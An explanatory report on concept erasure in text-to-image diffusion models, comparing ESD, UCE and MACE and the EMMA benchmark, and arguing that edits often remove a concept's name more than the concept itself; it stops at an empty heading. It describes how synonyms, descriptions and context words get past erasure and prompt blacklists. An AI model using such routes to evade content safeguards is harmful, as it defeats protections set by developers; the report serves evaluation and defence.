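# Erasing a name versus erasing what the name refers to in generative models

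## Names, descriptions and concepts in generative models

Concept erasure means changing a trained image model, or the procedure that samples pictures from it, so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as an object or a painter's style. It aims to avoid retraining the model from scratch, which is too expensive to repeat for every complaint. For language models the usual term is unlearning, which covers more broadly making a trained model lose data, knowledge or abilities. In both fields the thing to be removed is called the target concept, and engineers usually specify it by typing its name.

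Erasing a name from a generative model may not remove what the name refers to. *Erasing with Precision* (Fuchi and Takagi, 2025) gives an example. Fuchi and Takagi erased "Van Gogh style" from a text-to-image model using SPM (semi-permeable membrane), an add-on introduced in *One-dimensional Adapter to Rule Them All* (Lyu, Yang and colleagues, 2023). They then entered the prompt "A painting of starry night," which does not contain the painter's name, and the model still produced a picture in Van Gogh's style. Their explanation is that the phrase and the style occur together so often that one brings back the other.

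This is only one picture, and it is an imperfect example because the prompt comes close to naming Van Gogh's famous painting *The Starry Night*, though anyone who wanted his style removed would presumably want that painting removed too. But researchers treat the problem as common. *Beyond Text Prompts* (2026) lists prompts with a related meaning but different wording among the known ways to reactivate an erased concept, and *Stress Testing Concept Erasure with Large Language Model Agents* (2026) adds indirect cues and prompts that combine several ideas. It is therefore unclear whether these edits remove the concept itself or only its link to its usual name.

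### From a prompt to a picture

Much of the research uses Stable Diffusion, a family of open models built on the latent diffusion design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues described in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021). A tokenizer first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words, each with a number in a fixed vocabulary. A text encoder then turns the tokens into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers (vectors). The encoder is typically CLIP, a network trained on millions of captioned pictures (*Attend-and-Excite*, 2023). Texts with related meanings tend to get similar vectors. The encoder also mixes information between tokens, so "bank" gets a different vector after "river" than after "savings".

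Stable Diffusion generates an image from a latent, a compressed grid of numbers that starts as random noise. A denoising network takes the noisy latent and the text vectors and estimates which part of the latent is noise. The sampler subtracts some of that estimate and runs the network again, typically dozens of times. A decoder then expands the denoised latent into a full-size image.

The words get in through cross-attention layers inside the denoising network. Each position in the grid yields a query vector, and each token yields a key and a value. The layer compares every query with every key and turns the results into weights:

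$$M = \mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

Here $Q$ and $K$ hold the queries and keys, $d$ is the length of those vectors, and the entry $M_{ij}$ is the weight of token $j$ at position $i$. The layer outputs $MV$, the average of the values $V$ weighted by $M$. In *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control*, Hertz, Mokady and colleagues (2022) plotted these weights for a picture of a bear and a bird from Google's Imagen model. They found that the word "bear" had high weights at the bear's pixels, and that the early denoising steps already determine the picture's layout.

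A model can stop responding to a name and still be able to draw what the name refers to. The word "dog" contributes a few vectors. Most of what it takes to draw a dog (fur, muzzle, the way the legs bend) is in the weights of the denoising network, and the network can use those same weights when given other vectors. If an edit changes only what happens to the vectors for "dog", there is no particular reason for it to affect the image produced from a prompt about a wagging tail. Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) observe in *EMMA*, a benchmark for concept erasure, that many methods concentrate on the link between a concept and its name.

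A language model also starts from tokens and vectors, but it outputs text. Its layers pass information between the tokens of a question, and the last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The program picks one, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Training has made "Vincent" a likely continuation of "Who painted The Starry Night?" The model has no Van Gogh entry that an engineer could look up and delete, as a database might. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) makes this point about trained models in general. Some image models also generate a picture token by token. According to *Obliviate* (2026), erasure methods from language models and from diffusion models do not carry over directly to these image models, and much less research exists on them.

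### Four things people call removal

An engineer who wants to keep Van Gogh's style out of a product has at least four options, and people call all of them "removal".

The easiest method is to block words in the prompt. A blacklist can reject any request that contains "Van Gogh" without changing the model. Lyu and colleagues describe handmade lists as a common first defence that is easy to get around. For example, "A painting of starry night" passes a list that contains only the artist's name. Current products check more than words. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a language model that checks each request against the company's policy before the image model receives it.

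An output filter inspects the finished picture instead. Stable Diffusion 1.4 came with a safety checker that blacks out explicit images, as *Comprehensive Evaluation and Analysis for NSFW Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) notes. OpenAI also runs a monitor over each image before showing it. Such a filter has the advantage of not depending on how the user phrased the request, but it has to recognise the target. Bogen and colleagues argue that a filter that catches Spiderman probably learned from pictures of him, so the system as a whole still contains the information even if the image model does not.

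In concept erasure proper, the engineer edits the model by changing its weights, attaching a component such as SPM, or steering the denoising steps away from the target. *AEGIS* (2026) takes the optimistic view that fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) can fundamentally remove a concept, which would make external detectors unnecessary. Bogen and colleagues instead class model editing as suppression, along with output filters, because it makes unwanted outputs less likely but does not guarantee that the model can never produce them. The Starry Night picture supports their view, at least for SPM and that one style.

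Some researchers keep the word "removal" for training a new model without the material. This is often called the gold standard of unlearning, and it is very expensive. Even then, the new model may still be able to depict what was meant to be removed. CommonCanvas is an image model trained only on pictures with Creative Commons licences, with no unlicensed copyrighted images of Mickey Mouse among them. Given the prompt "Mickey Mouse", it still draws a recognisable one, because the training set included people's own photographs, for example from Disney World. To prevent this, developers would have to decide which holiday photographs count as material about Mickey Mouse, and then find them all.

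### Routes to a concept

A user can get a picture of a dog without using the word "dog". The table lists eight ways to get a model to produce a target, with one harmless example of each.

| Route | Target | Prompt or question |
|---|---|---|
| Canonical name (the ordinary word) | dog | "an image of a dog" |
| Variant (synonym, alias, nickname) | dog | "a pooch on a sofa" |
| Description | dog | "a loyal and energetic companion with a wagging tail" |
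| Subtype | vehicle | "a car" |
| Attribute plus noun | vehicle | "a red car" |
| Typical context | Eiffel Tower | "a landmark of Paris" |
| Translation | dog | "un perro en la playa" |
| Inference from other facts | the fact that Anna is Ben's aunt | "Who is the sister of Ben's mother?" |

Every row except the top one is an indirect prompt, meaning one that can lead to the target without its canonical name. The wagging tail example comes from Wei and colleagues, who also describe the vehicle, car, red car hierarchy of an earlier benchmark, SEE. The Paris example comes from Fuchi and Takagi, who asked the unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 for a guitarist in front of a landmark of Paris and got one picture containing both the Eiffel Tower and the Arc de Triomphe. They suggest the description "the dog appeared in Peanuts" for Snoopy.

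These routes overlap. Wei and colleagues count "kitten" as a variant of "cat", although a kitten is a young cat and so arguably a subtype. They also test run-together words such as "cutecat", which they class with the explicit prompts because these words still contain the name. "Starry night" could count as a typical context of Van Gogh's style or as a description of one of his paintings.

It is also unclear how many routes to a concept an erasure should close. A description of a dog identifies a dog, so if dogs are the target, any picture of one is a failure, however the prompt is worded. But "a landmark of Paris" doesn't identify the Eiffel Tower, so after a good edit to erase the tower, the model would still respond to that prompt, perhaps with a picture of the Arc de Triomphe alone. Fuchi and Takagi want something similar for people. After Elon Musk is erased, "a photo of Elon Musk" should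 ideally show a different person. An erasure can easily remove too much. Bogen and colleagues imagine an engineer who removes Spiderman by deleting everything about comic books, spiders, the colours red and blue, and the human form. That might well work, but it would also remove many neighbours, which are concepts close to the target that ought to survive.

Inference differs from the other cases because the answer need not be in the model. Bogen and colleagues describe a model that a company has retrained without one person's records. When a user enters that person's address and demographic details, the model reveals the person's state of health, based on what it learned about similar people. Neither deleting the records nor editing the person's name would prevent this.

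### Measuring leakage

Leakage occurs when a model still generates the target after it has supposedly been erased. To measure leakage, researchers write a set of prompts, generate several pictures from each, and use a classifier or another AI model to decide whether the target is present. Wei and colleagues generate 30 pictures per prompt and use a different classifier for each kind of target, such as one for everyday objects and one that covers 2,300 celebrity faces. Fuchi and Takagi generate five pictures per prompt and ask a GPT model a yes-or-no question about each, so a single picture changes a prompt's leakage rate by 20 percentage points.

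Detectors sometimes miss objects and sometimes report objects that aren't there. If a detector reports a dog in 5% of pictures without one, a model from which dogs have been completely erased will still appear to produce them in 5% of its pictures.

The unedited model may not produce the target from these prompts either. How often it does is the base rate. In the results of Wei and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 1.4 draws the right celebrity in about 90% of pictures when the prompt contains the name, but in only 4% when the prompt is a short description. If an edited model leaves the celebrity out of 98% of the description pictures, that is weak evidence of erasure, because the original model already left the celebrity out of 96%.

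The remedy is to divide one rate by the other, which gives the normalised recovery:

$$\text{normalised recovery} = \frac{\text{edited model's rate of producing the target}}{\text{original model's rate on the same prompts}}$$

Suppose the original model produces the target in 80 of 100 pictures and the edited model in 20. Normalised recovery is 20/80, or 25%. If the original had also produced it in only 20 of 100, leakage would still be 20%, but recovery would be 100%, and the edit would have had no effect on those prompts. With 100 pictures from each model, the 25% has a standard error of about five percentage points from sampling alone, treating the pictures as independent.

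Correcting for the unedited model's rates can reverse a conclusion. Concept ablation, one of the methods that Wei and colleagues tested, leaks celebrities in 29% of pictures generated from names and 9.3% of those generated from short descriptions, so it seems about three times as effective against descriptions. Dividing by the unedited model's rates gives recoveries of roughly 32% and 230%, which means the edited model produced the celebrity from descriptions more than twice as often as the original did. The second ratio is weak evidence that the erasure improved the likenesses, because the original's rate from descriptions was only 4%, and a handful of detector errors can account for much of either model's rate.

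For this reason, some researchers choose prompts that already have a high base rate. Fuchi and Takagi keep an indirect prompt only if it brings out the target in the original model, and let a language model rewrite it up to five times until it does. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) uses a prompt only if Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew the target in all five trial pictures. This test is stricter, but a prompt that works 80% of the time still has about a one in three chance of passing ($0.8^5 \approx 0.33$). The paper also includes tests on Stable Diffusion 3, where the same prompts may have a different base rate.

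In name-level erasure, normalised recovery is low for the canonical name and prompts close to it, but stays high on other routes to the concept. In concept-level erasure, it is low on every route. A single route with high recovery therefore rules out concept-level erasure, while low recovery on a list of prompts shows only that those prompts no longer recover the concept.

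## How image erasure methods use the name

An erasure method enforces only what is in its objective, the quantity that a training process or formula minimises. In the image erasure methods that later ones follow, the objective identifies the target by the vectors that the text encoder produces from its name. Any training pictures are ones the model itself generated when prompted for the target. It is therefore possible to tell from the objective alone, before any test, which ways of producing a concept an edit is bound to affect and which it may leave open.

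The three most important methods here are ESD (Erased Stable Diffusion, 2023), UCE (Unified Concept Editing, 2023) and MACE (Mass Concept Erasure, 2024). They are old for this field but remain the usual baselines. In October 2026, *Push-Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure* (Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues, 2026) compared a new method with all three, still on Stable Diffusion 1.4. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) covers newer image models and keeps UCE as a baseline because UCE works wherever plain matrices turn text vectors into keys and values. MACE does not carry over to models that generate a picture token by token.

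### ESD

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, start from a goal that concerns pictures. Let $P_{\theta^*}(x)$ be the probability that the original model generates picture $x$, and $P_{\theta^*}(c|x)$ the probability that $x$ deserves the label $c$. The edited model should follow

$$P_\theta(x) \propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c|x)^{\eta}}$$

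so that the more a picture looks like a horse, say, the rarer it becomes. The number $\eta$ sets the strength. Taken literally, this is a concept-level goal: the formula contains no prompt, and it penalises a picture of a horse whatever the user typed.

But a diffusion model outputs noise estimates, and nobody can read the probability of a whole picture off it directly. So Gandikota and colleagues use Bayes' rule to turn the goal into a target for those estimates:

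$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t) \leftarrow \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t) - \eta\left[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t) - \epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\right]$$

$x_t$ is a partly denoised latent at step $t$, $\theta^*$ is the frozen original model and $\theta$ is the copy being trained. Each update first generates $x_t$ from the copy with the prompt $c$. The frozen original then estimates the noise twice, once with $c$ and once with no prompt. The bracket is the difference between these two estimates, and training pushes the copy's estimate for $c$ in the opposite direction. If the original's estimate at some point in the grid is 13 with "horse" and 10 without (invented numbers), then at $\eta = 1$ the copy learns to output 7. Training takes 1,000 updates.

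The name is used as the prompt $c$, which is the artist's name for a style, the class name for an object, and the single word "nudity" for explicit pictures. The original goal included no prompt, but the training target constrains the copy's estimates only for $c$. It does not directly constrain the estimates for "a jockey clearing a hurdle", so any change in those is a side effect that depends on which weights the training changed.

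ESD comes in two variants. ESD-x trains only the cross-attention layers, where the text enters the network. ESD-u trains all the other layers, including the self-attention layers, where positions in the picture exchange information. The ESD paper motivates the split with two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". Cross-attention contributed to the car's features only when the word was present, but self-attention contributed to them in both pictures. Accordingly, ESD-x removed Van Gogh's style "specifically when his name is mentioned in the prompt", while ESD-u also removed parts of that style from pictures in other artists' styles.

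ESD-x and ESD-u also differ on I2P, a set of 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate pictures, though many contain no explicit word. For the sexual category, at $\eta = 3$, classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's pictures, 23% after ESD-x and 12% after ESD-u. Normalised recovery is therefore about 66% for ESD-x and 34% for ESD-u. Both variants minimise the same objective with the same word, and ESD-u was not trained on descriptions, so its advantage on unnamed nudity comes from training weights that act on every prompt.

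The paper tested the erasure of artists with prompts that named them, following patterns such as "Art by [artist]". Thirteen people rated, from 1 to 5, how confident they were that a picture came from a given artist, and ESD-x brought the average down from 3.21 to 1.12. This is good evidence only that the name stopped working. Even a name can still partly work after erasure. After ESD-u erased "church", a classifier still recognised a church in 54% of the pictures, compared with 74% before. Some of the pictures no longer had crosses but still showed the building.

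Later methods reused ESD's objective. Receler, for example, attaches a small eraser module to the model and, according to *Holistic Unlearning Benchmark* (2024), trains the module with that objective.

### UCE

UCE does without training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, adapted it from methods for editing facts in language models and visual assumptions in image models. It changes only the two matrices in each cross-attention layer that turn a text embedding into a key and a value. The engineer supplies a list $E$ of concepts to erase and a list $P$ of concepts to preserve, and UCE finds the new matrix $W$ that minimises

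$$\sum_{c_i \in E} \left\|Wc_i - v_i^*\right\|^2 + \sum_{c_j \in P} \left\|Wc_j - W^{\text{old}}c_j\right\|^2$$

Each $c_i$ is an embedding taken from the name. Its new output $v_i^*$ is the old matrix's output for a replacement text. For example, the replacement can be "art" when erasing the artist Kelly McKernan, and it is the empty prompt when erasing nudity. When a name has several tokens, UCE pairs the name's last token with the replacement's last token.

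This is an ordinary least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$W = \Big(\sum_{E} v_i^* c_i^T + \sum_{P} W^{\text{old}} c_j c_j^T\Big)\Big(\sum_{E} c_i c_i^T + \sum_{P} c_j c_j^T\Big)^{-1}$$

UCE's edit takes less than a minute. It requires no pictures of the concept being erased, because only the vector for the word "horse" represents horses in the calculation.

The formula also shows what happens to words on neither list. The matrix on the right must have an inverse, so UCE adds preservation terms along each axis of the embedding space, with some weight $\lambda$. In the simplest case there is one name $c$ to erase, and nothing else to preserve. A little algebra then gives the change in the output for any other embedding $w$:

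$$(W - W^{\text{old}})\,w = \frac{c \cdot w}{\|c\|^2 + \lambda}\,\left(v^* - W^{\text{old}}c\right)$$

Every embedding gets the same correction, scaled by its dot product with the name's embedding. A word whose embedding points in nearly the same direction as that of "horse" gets nearly the full correction. A word whose embedding is at right angles to it gets none, even if the word reliably makes the model draw a horse.

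The preserve list can make the erasure less complete. Suppose "saddle" is on the list to preserve pictures of saddles. If the original output for "saddle" includes some horse content, the second sum penalises any edit that removes it.

On ten object classes, UCE reduced the rate at which a classifier recognised the erased object from 78.2% to 2.6%, compared with 12.6% for ESD-u. (One passage of the UCE paper describes ESD-u as the variant that trains only cross-attention, but that variant is ESD-x.) This is impressive for a method that needs no training, but it measures how well UCE stops the model from generating an object from its name, which is what UCE was designed to do.

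Newer methods mostly change the calculation used to edit the matrix, and the engineer still specifies the target by typing a phrase. *Empty SPACE* (2026) starts from UCE's objective and looks for a solution in which most entries of the matrix are zero. *Orthogonal Concept Erasure for Diffusion Models* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) rotates the old matrix, whereas UCE adds a correction to it. Like UCE, it starts with embeddings of concepts to erase, replace and retain. Chatthee and colleagues add a penalty when the edited matrix's output for a token of the target phrase stays too similar to the old output, and they pull that output towards a generic concept the user chooses.

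### MACE

*MACE* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) lists "generality" among its requirements, meaning that the edited model should not draw the target when the prompt contains a synonym. The paper also says that the method needs no synonyms as input. The method takes a set of target phrases and works on them in three stages.

The vectors of the other words in a prompt also carry information about the name. When Lu and colleagues replaced the embedding of "puppy" in a prompt with the embedding of the marker that ends the prompt, the model still drew a puppy. An edit that changes only the name's own vectors would leave the information in the other words' vectors intact.

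MACE's first stage changes the keys and values of the words around the target name. For a target such as "airplane", it takes prompts that contain the word and the same prompts with a generic word such as "sky" in its place. It then solves a least-squares problem much like UCE's, so that each surrounding word produces the key and value it would have had next to "sky". This stage leaves out the name's own vectors.

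Next, MACE deals with the name. It trains a separate LoRA (low-rank adaptation, a small correction to a weight matrix built from two thin matrices) for each target. The original model draws eight pictures of the target, and a segmentation program outlines the object in each. Training then minimises

$$\sum_{i \in S}\sum_{l} \left\|A_{i,l} \odot R\right\|^2$$

where $A_{i,l}$ records how strongly each position in the picture attends to token $i$ in layer $l$, and $R$ is 1 inside the object's outline and 0 outside. $S$ contains the positions of the target phrase in the prompt. In other words, the part of the picture that shows the airplane must stop paying attention to the word "airplane".

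Finally, solving another least-squares problem merges all these corrections into one matrix, which gives each target phrase the output that its own LoRA would have given. Lu and colleagues merged corrections for up to 100 targets this way.

The name is present at every stage, as the source of the traces, the tokens in $S$ and the input to the merger. Cleaning up the traces covers more than the name's own vectors, but only what "airplane" adds to other words in the same prompt. It does not cover the concept, because it has no term for what the model associates with "runway" or "cockpit" when "airplane" is absent. $S$ is also empty in that case. Most of the erasing happens after the clean-up. In a test with 100 celebrities, a detector recognised the erased person in 96% of the original model's pictures, in 68% after the clean-up alone and in 4% after the full procedure.

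### A worked example

In this invented example, let $e_1$ be the embedding of the name "horse" and $e_2$ the embedding of descriptive words such as "mane, hooves, saddle". Both vectors have length 1, and they are perpendicular. The original matrix maps $e_1$ to 1 unit of a horse feature. It maps $e_2$ to 0.9 units of the same feature, because those words usually accompanied pictures of horses in training.

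An engineer now puts $e_1$ on UCE's erase list with a new output of 0, and $e_2$ on the preserve list. The solution is a matrix that turns $e_1$ into 0 and leaves $e_2$ at 0.9. Both sums in the objective are then exactly zero, so by its own measure the edit is perfect. Any other embedding in this two-dimensional space is a mixture of the two, which gives the following results:

| Prompt | Embedding | Horse feature before | After | Share left |
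|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name | $e_1$ | 1.00 | 0 | 0% |
| Synonym | $0.8e_1 + 0.6e_2$ | 1.34 | 0.54 | 40% |
| Looser synonym | $0.5e_1 + 0.87e_2$ | 1.28 | 0.78 | 61% |
| Description | $e_2$ | 0.90 | 0.90 | 100% |

For the synonym, the sum before the edit is $0.8 \times 1 + 0.6 \times 0.9 = 1.34$. The edit removes the 0.8 that came through the name's direction and leaves the 0.54 that came through the descriptive words.

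Erasure should therefore spread partly to unlisted words whose embeddings resemble the name's, but fail for inputs that share little with the name, even if they clearly refer to a horse. Taking $e_2$ off the preserve list would not help, because its dot product with the name is zero and so the correction does not change it. The engineer would also have to put the descriptive words on the erase list, which would affect the manes of lions and the saddles of bicycles too.

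In their own comparison, Lu and colleagues tested whether erasure spreads to synonyms. They erased ten object classes one at a time, generated 200 pictures from each name and from each of three synonyms, and used CLIP to classify the pictures. The table gives the average detection rates, with normalised recovery in brackets.

| Model | Prompt with the name | Prompt with a synonym |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 98.6% | 83.6% |
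| ESD-x | 26.9% (27%) | 31.6% (38%) |
| ESD-u | 18.3% (19%) | 16.3% (19%) |
| UCE | 13.5% (14%) | 23.2% (28%) |
| MACE | 8.5% (9%) | 10.5% (13%) |

All four methods suppressed synonyms that nobody had listed for them, so erasure does spread beyond the name. Under UCE, the method closest to the worked example, recovery was twice as high for synonyms as for names. Under ESD-u, which doesn't change the cross-attention layers where text enters the model, recovery was nearly the same for both. This is roughly what one would expect if the gap between names and synonyms arises in cross-attention.

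The averages hide large differences between classes, though. With UCE, recovery for automobiles rose from 5% for the name to 49% for synonyms, while for cats it stayed below 3% for both. Presumably some synonyms are much closer to the name than others. MACE's low figures come from its own developers, and they may be close to the lowest the test can produce. If CLIP had to assign every picture to one of the ten classes, it would sometimes assign a picture that showed none of them to the erased class.

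The ESD paper reports that erasure partly spreads between the Eiffel Tower's name and paraphrases of it. Wei and colleagues tested longer descriptions, which are more directly relevant to the prediction of failure.

### What the linear picture leaves out

Real embeddings are far from being at right angles to each other. *Birds of a Feather Flock Together* (Zaazou and Thomas, 2026) compared CLIP's vectors for 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp", with each word placed in the prompt "a photo of a ...". The average cosine similarity was between 0.61 and 0.70, depending on the version of CLIP (1 means the same direction, 0 a right angle). Some of this similarity comes from the shared wording, and these vectors represent whole prompts, whereas Stable Diffusion uses one vector per token. Still, if the overlaps are that large inside the image model, UCE's formula without a preserve list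 would apply more than half of the correction meant for the name to an unrelated word. This is a good reason to use preserve lists, and it makes the spread of an edit much harder to predict than in two dimensions.

The encoder also mixes context into each token's embedding. In a longer prompt, "horse" therefore doesn't have quite the embedding that the engineer took as $c_i$, and some of the name's effect sits in other tokens, as with the puppy. An edit can thus fall short even for prompts that contain the name. Keys affect the output only through the softmax, so a small change in a key can shift a lot of attention or almost none.

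The 40% that remains for the synonym is a share of an internal quantity, not the normalised recovery that a detector would measure in the pictures. If a faint trace of a horse survives the early denoising steps, the self-attention layers can build on it whatever the prompt contains, as they did with the car. But half the usual signal may equally be too weak to start a horse, in which case the model draws a field. Sun and colleagues found in a small experiment that halving all the weights in the key and value matrices made almost no difference to a picture of a cat, while a modest rotation of them changed what the picture showed. So the size of the remaining horse feature relative to everything else in the prompt probably matters more than its absolute size.

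The example does not describe some methods well, because they act at a different place. *Erasing Without Collateral Damage* (Upman, Jain and Gowda, 2026) introduced CARE, which leaves the weights alone and edits the value vectors while the model generates a picture. Like the earlier method it builds on, CARE records the value vector that the target's name produces and subtracts a component related to it from the values of the current prompt. In principle this could work on a prompt that describes a horse without naming it, because CARE acts on the horse feature after the words have produced it. However, a gate scales the subtraction according to how similar a token's value is to the recorded one. The value for "saddle" may contain some of the horse feature, but presumably it contains much more of the saddle feature, in which case CARE subtracts little.

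### Why context words can evoke an unnamed object

The worked example assumed that descriptive words yield 0.9 units of horse. This is plausible for the reason Fuchi and Takagi gave for the Starry Night picture. Captions with "jockey", "saddle" or "racecourse" accompany pictures with horses in them, whether or not the caption mentions the horse, so each of these words comes to add a little horse to the average that cross-attention computes.

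This works best if the text encoder treats a prompt as a bag of words, whose order and grammar hardly matter. A list of associated words then works as well as a proper description. Zaazou and Thomas argue that CLIP's text encoder is close to this. They found that the vector for a pair of words had a cosine similarity of 0.87 to 0.91 with the sum of the vectors for the single words, compared with 0.79 for BERT, an encoder trained on text alone. This is weaker evidence than it seems. If the vectors for two words have a cosine similarity of 0.65, each has a similarity of about 0.91 with their sum, so an encoder that ignored one of the words entirely would score just as well.

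Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) provide better evidence in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. They gave CLIP a picture of two objects and two captions with the colours swapped, such as "an orange square and a blue triangle" and "a blue square and an orange triangle". On three sets of artificial scenes, CLIP chose the right caption 50% to 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. *On the Brittleness of CLIP Text Encoders* (2025) reviews similar failures with word order, spatial relations, negation and counting.

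However, Koishigarina and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the text vectors alone, and it identified which colour belonged to which object in at least 99% of new captions. The text vectors therefore contain this information, and CLIP loses it only when matching text to pictures. Stable Diffusion receives the text vectors and learns its own way of using them, so CLIP's matching failures do not prove that the image model treats a prompt as a bag of words.

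How much an image model relies on word order affects which indirect prompts get around erasure more than it affects whether any do. If word order hardly matters, "jockey, hurdle, saddle" is enough to evoke a horse. A model that understands language better might respond less to that list, but it could follow "the animal that knights rode into battle". Neither prompt contains the word "horse", so editing the vectors for that word would do little to stop either one.

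## Image tests with synonyms and descriptions

In a small test in an appendix to the 2023 ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues erased descriptions of the Eiffel Tower and then asked for the tower by name. Most later tests do the reverse, erasing a name and then trying other words. They applied ESD-x separately to five descriptions, including "Parisian Iron Lady" and "The metallic lacework giant of Paris". With prompts such as "People biking towards the Eiffel Tower", the unedited model drew the tower in 79 of 100 pictures. The edited models drew it in 38 on average, a normalised recovery of 48%.

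Gandikota and colleagues conclude that ESD responds to the meaning of a phrase and does not overfit to its words, which is about half right. Only one of the five descriptions shares a word with "Eiffel Tower", so an edit tied to particular words would have left the figure near 79, while an edit to the concept would have brought it near zero. The test also can't distinguish the loss of the tower from a general loss of Parisian sights, because one of the erased phrases, "A famous landmark of Paris", also fits the Arc de Triomphe, and nobody counted pictures of other landmarks.

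An engineer who erases a name needs the reverse test, which shows what descriptions can still bring back. Gandikota and colleagues ran that as well, but they report only "similar results", without figures. Few developers of later methods looked further. Wei and colleagues list nine papers that introduced erasure methods between 2023 and 2026, and credit three of them with a test of indirect prompts. (Their list overlooks the Eiffel Tower appendix.)

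### How EMMA works

EMMA, which Wei and colleagues presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2026, is the most detailed test of this question. It covers 206 concepts in five domains: 79 everyday objects, 50 celebrities, 40 painters' styles, 30 brand logos and 7 kinds of inappropriate content, such as violence. Wei and colleagues erased them with ESD, UCE, MACE, concept ablation (CA) and Forget-Me-Not (FMN). CA trains the model to treat a name like a broader word, so that "cat" gives the same output as "animal". FMN trains the model to ignore the name.

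Each edited model then received up to five kinds of prompt:

| Kind | Prompts per concept | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Name | 1 | "an image of cat" |
| Prefix | 10 | "an image of cutecat" |
| Variant | 10 | "an image of kitten" |
| Short description | 5 | "Black canvas high-tops feature the iconic star circle emblem" (for Converse) |
| Long description | 5 | a more detailed version of a short description |

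ChatGPT wrote the variants and the descriptions. It was told to describe each object in one sentence without using the object's name or any variant of it. It was told to write the long descriptions by adding detail to the short ones, so the two sets are not independent. Celebrities and painters have no variants because Wei and colleagues found too few synonyms for proper names. At 30 pictures per prompt, each object gets 30 pictures from its name and 150 from short descriptions.

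To check that the descriptions identify their targets, Wei and colleagues showed 94 of them to four native English speakers, who picked the target from five options. They chose correctly for 91% of the short descriptions and 93% of the long ones, compared with 20% for guessing. They made no mistakes on objects and scored 80% on painters' styles. Picking from a shortlist is easier than naming the target unprompted. More importantly, the check only tests people, and the image model may be much worse at matching descriptions to their targets.

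### Results for objects

EMMA's erasing score is the percentage of pictures in which a detector does not find the target. For objects, MACE scores 98.6 with names, 90.5 with variants, 76.4 with short descriptions and 70.5 with long ones. The detector still found the object in 1.4% of pictures generated from names and 29.5% of those generated from long descriptions. Wei and colleagues conclude that current methods remove concepts only superficially.

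These scores combine the effect of the edit with the failures of the original model, which missed the object in 5.7% of pictures from names and 40.9% of pictures from variants. Wei and colleagues publish the original model's scores but do not divide by them, so the normalised recoveries below were calculated for this report from EMMA's main table, comparing each edited model with its own unedited version.

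| Model | Name | Prefix | Variant | Short description | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate, Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 94.3% | 76.1% | 59.1% | 70.7% | 76.8% |
| Recovery after MACE | 1.5% | 2.9% | 16% | 33% | 38% |
| Recovery after ESD | 11% | 12% | 30% | 46% | 50% |
| Recovery after UCE | 18% | 17% | 34% | 31% | 34% |
| Recovery after CA | 89% | 96% | 101% | 105% | 103% |
| Recovery after FMN (Stable Diffusion 2.1) | 102% | 102% | 104% | 101% | 101% |

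MACE is by far the best of the five at suppressing names, but when the prompt is a description, it still produces the erased object about as often as UCE does. A developer who tested only names would think MACE twelve times as thorough as UCE. Part of the difference on names probably comes from the replacement words. In EMMA, MACE maps every object to "sky", while UCE maps it to a broader word such as "animal", and a model asked for an animal will sometimes draw a cat.

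In the worked example with the horse, a description whose embedding has nothing in common with the name's would recover the object fully. In the tests, descriptions recovered between 31% and 50% for the three methods that erase objects, so the edits still removed at least half of what the original model could do. One likely reason is that real embeddings overlap a great deal. But these are averages over 79 objects, and an average of 38% could mean that every object is recovered about 38% of the time, or that some are always recovered and others never are.

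General damage to the model probably accounts for some of the suppression. Wei and colleagues also asked each edited model to draw neighbours of the erased object, such as a motorbike after erasing "bicycle". The unedited model drew the neighbour in 94.5% of pictures, compared with 86.0% after UCE, 79.4% after MACE and 74.6% after ESD. General damage that spoils pictures of motorbikes will presumably spoil some pictures of bicycles too, however the prompt is worded.

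The results for CA and FMN can't show whether erasing an object's name carries over to descriptions, because both methods barely erased the names. After CA, the model still drew the object from its name in 83.5% of pictures. Recovery is near 100% on every route because so little was erased. FMN also made the model worse at drawing unrelated objects, lowering its success rate from 92.9% to 75.0%.

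The settings may partly explain this. Wei and colleagues list 110 training iterations for CA, 35 for FMN and 200 for ESD, while the ESD paper used 1,000. It is also unclear which form of ESD they ran. They describe it as an edit to cross-attention, which would make it ESD-x, but they give two counts of trained weights, and the larger one fits ESD-u.

### Could the detector explain the gap?

Wei and colleagues checked their object detector by hand, using models from which they had erased the concept of a bicycle, a backpack, a cat or a fire hydrant. They labelled the objects in 50 pictures per concept and method, then divided the number of labels they and the detector agreed on by the number that either had given. This agreement score averaged 0.97 for the unedited model and about 0.68 for the edited ones.

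The score covers everything in the picture, so it is not the error rate for the erased object. In one example from a model edited to erase backpacks, the human labels were person, handbag and backpack, and the detector reported those three plus a suitcase. This picture scores 0.75 even though the detector correctly found the backpack, which had survived the erasure. The comparison with the unedited model is also uneven, because that model's pictures came only from prompts containing the name, whereas some of the edited models' pictures came from descriptions.

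False alarms alone are unlikely to explain MACE's result. The detector reported the target in 1.4% of the pictures from names, so at most 1.4% of those pictures were false alarms. To account for the 29.5% in pictures from long descriptions, false alarms would have to be about twenty times as common there. Descriptions tend to ask for busier scenes, which surely causes some errors, but probably not that many. Missed objects make the erasure look more complete than it is, since a backpack that the detector overlooks counts as erased.

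### Styles, logos and people

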